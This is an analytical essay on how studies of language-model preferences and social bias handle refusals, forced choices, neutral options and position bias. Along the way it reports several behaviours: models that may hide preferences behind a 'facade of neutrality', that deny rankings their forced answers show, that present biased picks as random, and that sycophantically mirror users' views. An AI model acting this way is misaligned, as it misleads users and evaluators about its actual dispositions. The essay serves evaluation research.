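Neutrality did not drop in every case. On puzzles about which of two events better explains a short story, Llama 3.1 8B was neutral 10 per cent of the time when it answered and 59 per cent when it judged a debate. But on political questions and matters of taste, all five models took sides far more often as judges. Radharapu and colleagues suggest that training may have produced only a "facade of neutrality".

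Judging would help researchers get past refusals if it exposed a preference missing from the model's answers. A simpler explanation is that a judge can prefer the better argument without preferring its conclusion. When the researchers replaced the texts with a bare "yes" and "no", the share of the same questions on which GPT-4o's verdict was a tie rose from 18 to 98 per cent. Its responses described the bare answers as unhelpful, so the ties don't prove that it had no view, but they do show that its verdicts depended heavily on the texts.

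Radharapu and colleagues reply that a judge's stance seems to be its own, because swapping in other models as debaters barely changed the results. But the stable result was the rate of ties, and a judge could call ties at a constant rate while still favouring a different side whenever the arguments changed.

They also ran a version that offered no neutral option but did not tell the model to pick a side. This was enough to turn many of GPT-4o's non-answers into choices. Its share of neutral answers fell from 94 to 78 per cent on the procon.org questions and from 84 to 30 per cent on a set of moral dilemmas.

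### Asking again until an answer comes

Another approach is to repeat the same prompt. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two people or groups. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and then a decision of only "A" or "B". Whenever a model declined or broke the format, the researchers asked again, up to ten attempts in total. Most models needed fewer than two attempts on average. The researchers thought many of the apparent refusals were formatting failures, but they gave no count.

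Their response rates by attempt allow a rough check on that impression. If a model fails at random, with the same chance p of a usable answer on every attempt, then the share of questions answered within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The next table compares this prediction with the recorded percentages for four of the slower models.

| Model | 1 attempt | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | Predicted after 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
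| Llama 3.2 1B | 44 | 65 | 76 | 88 | 98 | 69 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 57 | 73 | 80 | 86 | 92 | 82 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 81 | 85 | 87 | 90 | 92 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87 | 88 | 90 | 91 | 92 | 98 |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, comes close to the prediction, as one would expect from a model that often garbles the format. Claude 3.5 Sonnet departs from the prediction. It gave no valid answer to 13 per cent of questions on the first attempt, and nine more attempts produced valid answers to fewer than half of those, although random failures would have almost disappeared by the third attempt. Its non-answers must therefore cluster on particular dilemmas. Those dilemmas could be causing formatting failures, but persistent refusal seems more likely.

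Most of the roughly 60 models in this comparison ended at 99 per cent or more, so the study lost little data. But retrying hides how often a model fails to answer. If a model gives a usable answer to a dilemma one time in three, ten attempts will yield a recorded choice 98 per cent of the time, and that dilemma will then look the same as one the model answers every time. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of how models' political stances shift with what they know about the user, avoids this problem by reporting refusal rates from the first attempt. It resubmits an unanswered prompt up to five times and excludes it only if all six attempts fail.

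The layout of the prompt can matter as much as the number of attempts. In a second version, Samway and colleagues had models decide first and explain afterwards. GPT-4o, which had answered only 92 per cent of the dilemmas even with ten attempts, answered almost every one on the first attempt. GPT-4.1 nano's final response rate fell from 99 to 88 per cent.

### When a pressed answer counts as a preference

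Two replies printed by Samway and colleagues show that pressing a model for an answer can bring out a relevant consideration or create the appearance of a preference. In the first, a model asked to choose between saving two homeless people and two executives reasoned that a coin flip would be morally preferable. It couldn't flip one, so it saved the homeless people because they might lack the resources to recover from injury. An answer of "it's a toss-up" would have concealed that consideration. In the second, a model choosing between two criminals and two women found no justifiable reason to favour either pair, called the decision essentially random, and took the first pair on the list. The data record this as a valid choice to save the criminals over the women.

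Both replies passed the format check, although with an order swap the second would probably average out to an even split.

Pressing a model for an answer is easiest to justify when the model has made a choice but the program processing its responses can't identify it. Asking again, or writing a better program, then recovers real data. Pressing is also reasonable when the model holds back out of caution, provided the researcher can check the answer, as with factual questions. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) uses a two-pass test that repeats each refused question with an instruction always to answer, and most models then rarely refuse. Researchers can compare these second answers with the correct ones to see whether a model knew what it had declined to say.

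There are no correct answers against which to check a model's stated preferences, so the nearest substitute is whether a forced answer agrees with what the model does when it isn't pressed, or is pressed differently. Forced answers to the Political Compass Test placed Mistral and GPT-3.5 in the same quarter of the chart under every phrasing, which suggests that a broad average over 62 items reflects something real. But about one in three answers to individual propositions reversed in open-ended writing. Questions about whose life to save rely much more on individual comparisons than on broad averages.

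A user who presses a model for an opinion may also supply the answer. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), three simulated users with different personas discussed each of 38 topics with a model. When they asked for its opinion directly, Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8 per cent of conversations, but it refused all three users on only three topics. About three quarters of its refusals were therefore on topics where it did not refuse at least one other user. When the users argued for a position instead of asking, refusals fell to 1 per cent or less for every model, but sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, was high. A researcher who counted only non-answers would think arguing was the best method, but would largely be recording the user's opinion.

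In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems in which a simulated user mentioned a political identity in passing, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. He counts a reply that takes no position as a refusal and treats refusal as a result in its own right. All six systems agreed with the user about whether pineapple belongs on pizza. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT answered every user and mirrored their views, while Google's Gemma refused every user, even when pressed. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35 per cent of the time and almost never answered anyone else.

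If a researcher dropped Claude's non-answers, its measured position on abortion would come almost entirely from conversations with strongly conservative users. Pressing Claude further would help only if it worked about equally well no matter who was asking.

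## The "always A" answer read as indifference: Utility Engineering

A language model told to respond with only "A" or "B" can comply and still avoid choosing, by giving the same letter whichever option it stands for. A format check will not catch this. Mazeika and colleagues noticed the pattern in the models they tested for *Utility Engineering* and concluded that it is how a model expresses indifference when the prompt leaves no other way to do so. If they are right, an "always A" result is a measurement showing that the model values the two options equally.

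### A forced choice with no stated rule for non-answers

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, released the first version of the study in February 2025 and presented a later one at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that year. The study covers 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old. The researchers put 8,965 pairs of outcomes to each model, ten times in each order, which gave about 179,000 answers per model. From these they fitted a mean and a variance for each of the 500 outcomes, or 1,000 numbers per model.

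They summarise the results with two figures. Average confidence is the share of answers that went to the more popular option in a pair, averaged over all pairs, so its lowest possible value is 50 per cent. Accuracy is how often the fitted utilities predict the more popular option in pairs that the researchers kept out of the fitting. GPT-4o had an average confidence of 90.3 per cent and an accuracy of 92.0 per cent. A simulated model that answered at random scored 58.7 and 50.3. (Its confidence is above 50 because 20 coin flips seldom split exactly evenly.)

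Mazeika and colleagues don't say, in describing the prompts or the fitting, how they handle a reply that contains neither letter. They write only that they normalise the 20 responses into a distribution over the two outcomes, which could mean dropping non-answers or splitting them between the options. In the earlier example with 60 non-answers out of 100, that choice changed the gap from 0.67 to 0.25.

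In an online discussion of the study, its first author said the team had tried to prevent refusals by asking about saving people with a terminal illness, instead of asking which group of people the model preferred. He added that several phrasings had given very similar results.

In a later paper, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities in the same framework and state that they gave each option half a vote whenever they could not read a reply. They also set the temperature to 0, which they describe as matching the original protocol, although Mazeika and colleagues used 1.0. At temperature 0, each option gets exactly half the votes whether a model says "A" in both orders or refuses in both, so the vote share cannot distinguish the two.

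### From a letter to a tie

The argument for indifference is in an appendix and begins with pairs on which a model's confidence was below 70 per cent. In a random sample of these, GPT-4o often favoured the letter A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. These tendencies also held across each model's low-confidence pairs as a whole.

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that a model with no preference between two options gives the same letter each time as a placeholder. Another model might choose a letter at random. In both cases, averaging over the two orders of the options gives a roughly even split.

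They then fitted utilities with and without this averaging across a wide range of models, and found that averaging made the utilities much better at predicting held-out choices. They call this "strong evidence" that order effects are a learned way of indicating neutrality. They add that the underlying preferences are still suitable for fitting, as long as accuracy is high once averaging has removed the order effects.

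GPT-4o's average confidence of 90.3 per cent limits how many pairs this argument can apply to. Every pair on which it always answered "A" has a confidence of 50 per cent, so even if its confidence on all other pairs was 100 per cent, at most 19 per cent of pairs could be of this kind. Smaller models were less confident, so always answering "A" could account for more of their answers.

Selecting low-confidence pairs also produces part of the pattern. If a model says "A" in both orders, for whatever reason, each option's averaged share is 50 per cent and the pair falls below the cut-off. Finding the habit among low-confidence pairs therefore doesn't show that weak preferences cause it.

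### A plain bias would pass the same test

Suppose instead that the model does prefer one option, but that something about the letter A, or about coming first, also pushes it towards that answer. Let d be the gap between the utilities of x and y, with a combined spread of 1, and let b be the strength of the push. Then

P(x chosen when x is Option A) = Φ(d + b)

P(x chosen when x is Option B) = Φ(d − b)

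The table compares a model that has this bias, with b = 2, to one that answers "A" only when the gap is exactly zero and otherwise picks the option it prefers. Each figure is the percentage of answers in which the model picks x.

| Gap d | Bias: x first | Bias: x second | Bias: average | Placeholder: x first | Placeholder: x second | Placeholder: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 2 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
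| 0.5 | 99 | 7 | 53 | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| 1 | 100 | 16 | 58 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 75 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| 3 | 100 | 84 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Averaging over both orders improves the fit whether "always A" reflects indifference or position bias. With only one order, the apparent winner of an affected pair depends on which option came first, and utilities can't predict that because they contain no information about order. Averaging cancels this effect. The average also rises steadily with the gap in utility under either explanation, so it ranks the options correctly. A large improvement in fit may even favour bias, because bias distorts many pairs besides exact ties.

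If the model uses A as a placeholder for indifference, an averaged share near 50 per cent correctly indicates a gap near zero, but if the model is biased towards A, averaging hides real preferences. With a true gap of 1, an unbiased model would pick x 84 per cent of the time. The bias reduces the averaged share to 58 per cent, which the Thurstonian formula converts into a gap of 0.20. A true gap of 3 becomes 1.41. Because the smaller gap shrinks to a fifth of its size and the larger one to about half, the bias would distort any exchange rate that a researcher computed from them.

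The accuracy score also can't confirm that the options in an "always A" pair have nearly equal utilities. Mazeika and colleagues convert each pair's share into a winner before they score the prediction, and an exact 50–50 split has no winner.

The answers that the researchers already have could provide a better test. In the online discussion, a critic wondered about estimating the pull of the favoured position along with the utilities, instead of averaging it away. That amounts to adding b to the formula. A researcher could then look at pairs for which comparisons with other options imply a moderate gap, such as 1. A biased model would still mostly answer "A" in both orders, whereas a model with a placeholder for ties would mostly pick the better option in both. (The critic later doubted that the idea was a good one, and said that the argument about expressing neutrality made a lot of sense.)

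Option A always comes first in the standard prompt, so changing the labels would show whether the letter or the position is responsible. Mazeika and colleagues tried other labels, such as "Red" and "Blue" or "1" and "2", and found that GPT-4o's fitted utilities stayed much the same. But those utilities come from answers averaged over both orders, so their stability doesn't show whether the new labels changed the order effect.

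Order effects also become rarer as models become more capable. Mazeika and colleagues take this to mean larger models are less often indifferent. It could equally mean that larger models are better at ignoring the order of the options.

### A car against three sums of money

The study's most intuitive evidence is an example. The researchers asked GPT-4o to choose between a car and a sum of money, in both orders:

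| Sum offered against the car | Car is Option B | Car is Option A | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | B | A | Prefers the car |
| $3,000 | A | A | Indifferent |
| $10,000 | A | B | Prefers the money |

This shows that GPT-4o does more than repeat a letter. It has a preference at either end of the sequence, and the "always A" answer appears in between, where one would expect the car and the money to be close in value. However, a bias towards A produces the same sequence, because the model picks the preferred option in both orders when the gap is larger than b and picks A in both when it is smaller.

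The steps are also too large to tell indifference from incomparability. The small-improvement test checks whether a slight change settles the choice, but $10,000 is more than three times $3,000. The example is compatible with GPT-4o saying "A" in both orders only between $2,900 and $3,100, or all the way from $1,100 to $9,900.

If GPT-4o always prefers more money to less, at most one sum can exactly equal the car in value, although random variation would make sums close to it look equal too. If the "always A" answers covered a range of several thousand dollars, incomparability would describe them better than indifference.

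A bias would also create a band of "always A" answers, but the band's width would be limited. Suppose GPT-4o reliably picks the larger sum in both orders when it compares $2,000 with $3,000, or $3,000 with $4,000. Each of those gaps must be larger than b, so $2,000 and $4,000 are more than 2b apart, and the car can't be within b of both. If GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders when comparing the car with each of the three sums, a constant bias towards A could not explain it.

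This reasoning assumes that every pair has the same spread. As with the cottages, a very large variance for the car could look like incomparability. With such a variance, GPT-4o would not reliably prefer a slightly better car to the original, so the researcher should check that it does.

A model that objects to ranking two lives, but must answer "A" or "B", might give the same letter every time, whatever the options are. Averaging over the two orders would then turn its refusal into a tie, as half-win coding does, but no reply would look like a refusal. This can't fully explain GPT-4o's forced answers, because they also produced the unequal exchange rates between nationalities for which the study became known.

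### Decisive answers and complete preferences

Mazeika and colleagues use the same forced answers to argue that preferences become more complete as models improve. They measure average confidence, which rises with a model's score on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark (a correlation of 87.3 per cent). They interpret this rise as "a form of emerging completeness".

Forced answers can show that a model has become more decisive, but they can't show that it has no ranking, because the prompt produces a choice either way. A model that had no view on any of the 500 outcomes and always picked the one with the shorter description would choose the same outcome in both orders, so its average confidence would be 100 per cent. It would never pick x over y, y over z and z over x. The fitted utilities would track length and predict its choices almost perfectly. It would therefore do better than GPT-4o on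 all the study's measures of coherence, despite having no preferences about the outcomes.

Mazeika and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They write that confidence alone leaves it unclear whether a model's preferences are coherent or "merely random arrangements", so they use the other two measures to decide. These rule out random answers, since the largest models gave circular preferences in fewer than 1 per cent of the triples checked. But they don't rule out an arbitrary rule that the model applies consistently, such as one about length. The robustness checks vary the language, punctuation, labels and wording of the question, and most of these changes would leave such a rule intact.

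Nobody has shown that GPT-4o follows such a rule, and it would be a strange coincidence if one led it to rank large sums of money above small ones. A more plausible worry is that a model has real preferences about many pairs and falls back on a default for the rest. It might default to one letter, which swapping the order of the options can detect, or to options with some feature in their descriptions, which swapping can't detect.

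Later work has adopted the indifference reading without testing it again. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, GPT-5.1 compares 144 classroom scenarios two at a time, answering five times in each order. The paper credits Mazeika and colleagues with showing that order effects "primarily signal indifference", and averages across the two orders so that these effects become roughly even splits. One of its main conclusions is that GPT-5.1 does not remain neutral on questions that divide education experts. But the prompt allowed only "A" or "B", so the model could express neutrality only by splitting its answers or repeating a letter. The study shows which scenarios GPT-5.1 favours when it has to choose, but not whether it would take a side if it could decline.

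### The argument over forced answers

When the study appeared, critics in online discussions questioned what could be learned from its forced answers. One suggested that readers might take an exchange rate between lives to predict the advice a model would give in a military conflict, the weights it would use to compare charities, or the number of accidental deaths it would tolerate if it ran a company. Researchers could test all of these in simulations, but the critic thought that answers to A-or-B questions offered very little evidence about any of them.

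Another critic compared the models with people. Someone asked such a question may think its premise is flawed, or prefer to do nothing, but still pick an option because the format requires one. Their answer may have almost no connection to what they would do in a real situation. Another participant objected that such answers would not be so consistent. The critic replied that they might be consistent within the experiment and still not generalise beyond it.

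The first author responded that economists often use forced choices to measure utility. People who are indifferent also have to pick something, and they may always pick "A" or choose at random. He saw no problem because random utility models, which include the Thurstonian model, correctly treat both as indifference.

He is right about people who are known to be indifferent. But the critic was describing someone who rejects the question, and the model would also record that person's answers as indifference. The formula works correctly on the choices it receives, but researchers can't use it to learn why someone made them.

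The first author had a better answer to the charge that the preferences exist only in the experiment. He argued that values about hypothetical situations are worth studying in themselves. His example was that most of us would worry about someone who says they hate people from a certain country, even if that person had not hurt anyone. The researchers also asked open questions without A-or-B answers, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and compared the replies with the model's fitted utilities. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This shows that the utilities carry over to another way of asking, although the model still has to name a single painting. A third critic pointed out that no painting was at risk and that the model could easily tell.

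That critic also reran some of the experiments with the released code. When the life of a Muslim was Option A and $30 was Option B, GPT-4o-mini chose the money 68 per cent of the time. With the options swapped, it chose the life almost every time. Averaged over both orders, it chose the life about 66 per cent of the time, which is low enough to count as a weak preference. But in the full experiment, the same model ranked nearly all sums of money below the lives. If the $30 result is sound, order can strongly affect the choice even between options that the model does not rank equally, which supports reading the effect as bias rather than indifference.

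It may not be sound. The first author tried the prompt and found that the model saved the life more than 95 per cent of the time. When the critic repeated the prompt, the model sometimes favoured the money by about 60 to 40 and sometimes the life by about 90 to 10.

The critic also tested a different wording. The original prompt describes who is saved in each option but not what happens to everyone else. When the critic added who would die, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed much weaker preferences between religions and nationalities. The first author answered that the new wording described different states of the world, so the utilities should not be identical. He agreed that the models do not have a single utility function.

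### Offering a model what it prefers

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether forced-choice utilities influence what a model does. They used seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, and four groups of outcomes. One group concerned saving the lives of people from different religions, another people from different countries, and a third animals of different species. The fourth consisted of political policies. For each model and group, they fitted utilities to forced choices and checked them against the 5 per cent of pairs they had held out. Accuracy averaged 0.944 and was never below 0.889, so by the usual standard the preferences were highly coherent.

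They then used the outcomes as prizes. A model had to write an essay, the abstract of a grant proposal or a report on a technical failure, or translate a Chinese passage into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version that outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other models judged each pair of texts, in both orders, without seeing the prizes.

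If the models cared about the outcomes, they should write better text for the prize they preferred. The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Larger gaps in utility did not help, nor did letting the models reason before they wrote an essay.

The same set-up could detect better writing. Telling a model to make the greatest possible effort raised its win rate to 76.8 per cent, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling it "world-class" instead of "skilled" gave 61.2 per cent. The models also responded to the prizes. When the prize was harmful, their texts won only 40.5 per cent of the time against texts written with no prize. This figure probably understates the effect, because the researchers had removed outright refusals,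 the strongest possible reaction to a harmful prize.

Zhou and Ackerman also had to handle non-answers from their panel of judges, which declared a tie in 4,535 of the 8,400 comparisons between preferred and less preferred outcomes. The researchers dropped these ties. Counting each one as half a win would make little difference here, moving the result from 51.2 to about 50.6 per cent.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices should not count as evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model. The experiment supports this only for the quality of writing. Developers train assistants to do good work whatever the reward, so a model might value an outcome without writing a better essay to bring it about, but could still act on that preference when asked to allocate money or give advice. They also did not test the most capable models available, because of the cost.

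Zhou and Ackerman's experiment weakens the evidence behind the "always A" argument, although it does not directly test that argument either. It compares outcomes from opposite ends of a ranking, and order effects matter most for close pairs. Mazeika and colleagues infer indifference from an improvement in held-out accuracy, but this measures how well utilities predict further answers to the same kind of question. Zhou and Ackerman's models scored very high on it even though their writing showed no sign of the preferences in question.

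## Adding a neutral answer: lives in eleven countries and tests of social bias

Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates between human lives from prompts that gave GPT-4o no way to call two lives equal. The options described different numbers of people from different countries being saved from terminal illness. According to the fitted utilities, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It valued Chinese lives above American ones and Pakistani lives above Chinese ones. It would also trade about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. Mazeika and colleagues call such results "deeply ingrained biases" and add that the model may deny them if asked outright.

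Two later studies added a neutral option to comparisons between groups of people. The inequality between nationalities disappeared in one study, while biases between men and women mostly remained in the other, at least by the researchers' account.

### Lives on a scale with a midpoint

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the lack of a neutral option had produced the ranking of nationalities. For the same 11 countries, they had GPT-4o rate its preference on a scale instead of answering "A" or "B". One scale had four points, so every answer favoured one country. The other had a fifth point in the middle, "No preference". They put all 55 pairs of countries to the model in both directions, three times each, at a temperature of 1.0, for a total of 330 answers on each scale.

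They converted the ratings to a range from 0 to 1 and averaged them to give each country a score. On the four-point scale, some countries scored higher than others. On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "No preference" in 100 per cent of comparisons, and every country scored exactly 0.50.

When answers are this uniform, different ways of treating non-answers give very different results. Counting each neutral answer as half a win for both countries gives every country the same utility, dropping the neutral answers leaves no data to fit, and forcing an answer produces a ranking.

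Khan and colleagues point out that they averaged ratings and did not fit exchange rates. Their four-point result therefore shows that GPT-4o ranked countries when it had no neutral option, but it doesn't show how many lives in one country GPT-4o would trade for lives in another. The two methods also treat weak preferences differently. Suppose a language model mildly prefers country X to country Y every time. On the four-point scale, X scores 0.67 each time. If the model can answer only "A" or "B", it always picks X. A Thurstonian model estimates the strength of a preference from its consistency, so it would fit a very large gap between the utilities of X and Y.

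### What "No preference" could mean

Khan and colleagues conclude that a model's answers are "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms". On this view, the ranking is an artefact because GPT-4o has no preference between nationalities and chooses based on some incidental cue when the prompt makes it pick one.

That explains why a ranking appears, but not why the exchange rates were so far from 1, because a tie-breaker matters only when there is a tie. If GPT-4o valued all lives equally, it should choose to save five Americans over one Japanese person even in a forced choice. A rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life implies the opposite choice. So either GPT-4o gave American lives less weight, at least in this format, or it answered by country regardless of the numbers. It might do the second if it treated the whole question as one it shouldn't answer.

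Alternatively, training may have taught GPT-4o to answer "No preference" because it is socially acceptable, regardless of the pattern in its other choices. OpenAI's rule against showing preference based on protected traits would encourage this. Mazeika and colleagues had already reported that the model may deny its ranking when asked, and on their view choosing the midpoint is another denial.

Khan and colleagues present their experiment as a case study in how an evaluator could manipulate a result by leaving out the neutral option. But an evaluator could also add a neutral option to make GPT-4o look fair.

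Varying the number of lives on the five-point scale would help to decide between these explanations. Khan and colleagues report one score per country, which doesn't show how the answers depend on numbers. If GPT-4o values lives equally, it should leave the midpoint when the choice is between one person in Japan and ten in the United States. If it still answers "No preference", it can't be reporting equal value, because ten lives would then be worth more than one. It would be declining to compare. (The researcher should also check that it prefers saving ten people in Japan to saving one, in case it thinks that numbers never matter.)

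Some evidence suggests that a model can give balanced answers while its internal activity leans politically. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) used a probe, a simple classifier that detects a property in a model's internal activity, to score how partisan that activity was. The instruction-tuned model wrote neutral replies to all 84 prompts, yet almost all its scores fell slightly on the Republican side.

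This is a problem for the view that forcing an answer exposes a hidden lean, because studies with forced-choice questionnaires tend to place language models on the left. If this model's forced answers also leaned left, they would point the opposite way from its internal activity. The average offset was small, though, and might only reflect where the probe set its zero. *The Neutral Mask* also notes that a political questionnaire can't distinguish a liberal bias from default answers that coincide with liberal ones. The same problem arises with questions about lives in different countries.

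### Rewording the question and reasoning first

The exchange rates also depend on how the forced choice describes its options. The critic who added who would die, in the online discussion of the study, reran the experiment with both wordings. The original wording set 600 Christians saved against 500 Muslims saved. In the new wording, one option was that 600 Christians are saved and 500 Muslims die, and the other was the reverse. GPT-4o's exchange rates moved much closer to 1:

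| Exchange rate | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The order of the groups stayed the same. Exchange rates are exponentials of utility gaps, so their logarithms better show how much of the preference remained. The logarithm of the American rate fell from 1.82 to 0.53, so about 30 per cent of the gap remained, relative to the model's sensitivity to numbers.

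One possible explanation is that the new wording, which states each number twice, simply made GPT-4o more sensitive to numbers. That should shrink the logarithms of all the rates by roughly the same proportion. This fits the two rates between countries, whose logarithms both fell by about 70 per cent, but not the rates between religions, where the logarithm of the Christian rate fell by about 80 per cent and that of the Muslim rate by about 45 per cent.

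The critic suggested that GPT-4o had been judging the options as news, by what each implied about the world. The original prompt describes the options as observations about the world and asks which implied state of the world the model prefers. Suppose the options are that someone in Nigeria has been cured of malaria and that someone in the United States has. The American case is worse news in one respect, because it suggests an outbreak where malaria is rare. Someone could therefore prefer the Nigerian news without thinking that an American life is worth less.

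The first author replied that people die of terminal illness everywhere, so learning of such cases implies nothing unusual about a country. That is a fair answer to the malaria example, but it doesn't explain why spelling out the deaths reduced the rates so much. The NeurIPS version of the study concedes the related point that each model is free to assume its own background facts, so a model that believes cancer has already been cured may place little value on news of a cure.

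In the same discussion, the first author reported that letting the model reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1. He compared the two sets of values to fast and slow thinking in people and said the results would soon be in the paper, but the NeurIPS version does not include them. That version moves the exchange rates from the main text to an appendix and keeps the figure of ten American lives for one Japanese life. His remark is therefore the only evidence for the effect of reasoning on these rates, and there are no published numbers to check.

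### Ten models and "Prefer not to answer"

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, reached a very different conclusion about neutral options. Their main analysis covers ten open models, with 14 to 120 billion parameters, and five sets of questions about social bias:

- StereoSet and RedditBias pair a sentence that fits a stereotype with one that contradicts it. The model judges which is more unusual.
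- BBQ asks about a situation whose description doesn't contain the answer.
- DiscrimEvalGen asks which person should receive some benefit when the candidates belong to different groups.
- DecodingTrust-Toxicity presents a toxic statement and asks which group is more likely to have produced it.

One simplified question from the study is whether a school should hire Mary or James to teach maths. None of the questions gives enough information to determine a correct answer. The models reasoned step by step and answered each question 25 times for each order of the options. Marcuzzi and colleagues measured the parity gap, which is the percentage of choices for one side minus the percentage for the other. An even split gives 0, and always choosing the same side gives 100.

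They then added a third option, "Prefer not to answer", which always came last. For questions about one group at a time, the extra option was "Skip". The next table gives the median results for gender across the ten models. The parity gaps are absolute values.

| Test | Neutral answers (%) | Gap without neutral option | Gap with neutral option | Models whose gap moved by 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
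| StereoSet | 3 | 59 | 60 | 1 of 10 |
| RedditBias | 18 | 73 | 80 | 4 of 10 |
| BBQ | 98 | 24 | 9 | 9 of 10 |
| DiscrimEvalGen | 93 | 19 | 21 | 6 of 10 |
| DecodingTrust-Toxicity | 25 | 95 | 97 | 3 of 10 |

Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that the neutral option has only a marginal effect and rarely moves the parity gap by more than 5 percentage points. They write that when a model does commit to an answer, its preferences closely resemble those in the forced version. They also found little relation between how often a model abstains and how large its parity gap is, and they warn that judging models by abstention gives "a deceptive sense of safety".

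The warning is sound, but the paper's figures don't support the word "rarely". The gap moved by at least 5 points in 23 of the 50 combinations of model and test, and 15 of those were on BBQ and DiscrimEvalGen, where models abstained most. The gap is the difference between two shares, so a 10-point change in the gap moves each share by 5 points. Even if we count only changes of at least 10 points in the gap, 13 combinations changed. The figures may understate some changes, because a gap that reversed direction would appear only as a change in size.

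On StereoSet, the gap could hardly have moved for most models, because they almost never chose the neutral option.

### What the dropped answers contained

Marcuzzi and colleagues must have excluded non-answers when they calculated the gaps with a neutral option. Qwen 3.5 27B, for example, abstained 84 per cent of the time on the toxicity test and still has a gap of 63 points. If its abstentions had counted as ties, the gap could not have exceeded 16. Treating the non-answers differently would have led to a different conclusion.

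This matters a lot for Llama 3.1 70B, which chose "Prefer not to answer" 91.9 per cent of the time on DiscrimEvalGen. The table below converts its parity gaps into utilities, with a combined spread of 1 as in the earlier worked example. The half-win row is an estimate from the published figures.

| Treatment | Parity gap | Share for the favoured side (%) | Gap in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force an answer | 77.4 | 89 | 1.21 |
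| Offer a neutral option and drop it | 32.6 | 66 | 0.42 |
| Offer a neutral option and code it as half a win | 2.6 | 51 | 0.03 |

The published figures also give a rough idea of which answers the neutral option replaced. Suppose that it diverts some answers and leaves the rest as they were. If q is the share of answers diverted, then

forced gap = (1 − q) × gap among remaining answers + q × gap among diverted answers

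For Llama 3.1 70B, this puts the gap at about 81 points among the diverted answers, compared with 33 among those that remained. The model abstained most where its forced answers leaned most heavily to one side, so its answers are, in statistical terms, missing not at random.

A Llama 4 model shows the opposite pattern on the same test. It abstained 38.4 per cent of the time, and its gap rose from 21.6 to 35.0. The formula gives a gap of almost zero among the diverted answers, as one would expect if the model uses the neutral option to express indifference. Llama 3.1 70B seems to use that option to avoid stating a preference.

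Both calculations are approximate, because adding an option may also change the remaining answers. But they suggest that "Prefer not to answer" can replace answers that would otherwise be evenly split in one model and strongly favor one option in another. Comparing the forced and unforced answers to each question could test this directly.

### Claims to have chosen at random

Models sometimes also profess neutrality by picking an option and describing the pick as random. Marcuzzi and colleagues looked at cases where a model made such a claim in both orders of a question. Random picks would favour the same side in both orders half the time, but on StereoSet the ten models' picks did so between 59 and 82 per cent of the time. The researchers found these claims by searching for keywords, a method they admit is brittle.

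They therefore also told the models outright to answer at random. The results varied more than is clear from their summary that most models respond "anything but randomly". On StereoSet, the gap stayed at 62.8 points for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had retrained, but fell from 65.2 to 2.8 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Two recent Qwen models also came within about 5 points of zero.

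*Value Leakage* (2026) found similar behaviour when models chose between activities. They leaned towards the activity they favoured but rarely admitted it, and presented the decision as random or as their best attempt at randomness. The researchers estimate the share of biased answers as

2 × (p − 0.5)

where p is how often the model picks its favourite. If p is 0.8, the result is 0.6, as though the model had followed its preference 60 per cent of the time and tossed a fair coin for the rest. This reverses the earlier correction for coin flips, which estimated how many answers were random.

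GPT-4o's answer of "No preference" about nationalities is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that it values people of different nationalities equally. But these findings don't show that the answer hides a preference, because a model that picks the midpoint makes no further choice that could reveal one.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The disagreement is smaller than the conclusions suggest. Of the five bias tests, DiscrimEvalGen most resembles a question about whose life to save, because both ask who should receive a benefit. Nine of the ten models abstained on it at least 83 per cent of the time, not far from GPT-4o's 100 per cent.

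Khan and colleagues counted neutral answers as a score of 0.50, which has the same effect as half-win coding, while Marcuzzi and colleagues dropped them. If GPT-4o had taken a side in even 1 per cent of the comparisons between countries, dropping the rest might have produced a ranking. If Marcuzzi and colleagues had coded abstentions as ties, the gaps on BBQ and DiscrimEvalGen would have fallen below 7 points for every model except Llama 4 on DiscrimEvalGen. A model that always abstains produces no ranking under any treatment that keeps the neutral option, but when a model abstains only some of the time, how much its other answers matter depends on how the researcher treats the neutral ones.

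The topic also affects whether a model abstains. The questions in StereoSet and RedditBias are about what is unusual, and those in the toxicity test are about who probably made a statement. A model can have a belief about either without preferring one group to the other, so it has less reason to abstain. Such a belief isn't a utility, though it may still be a harmful stereotype.

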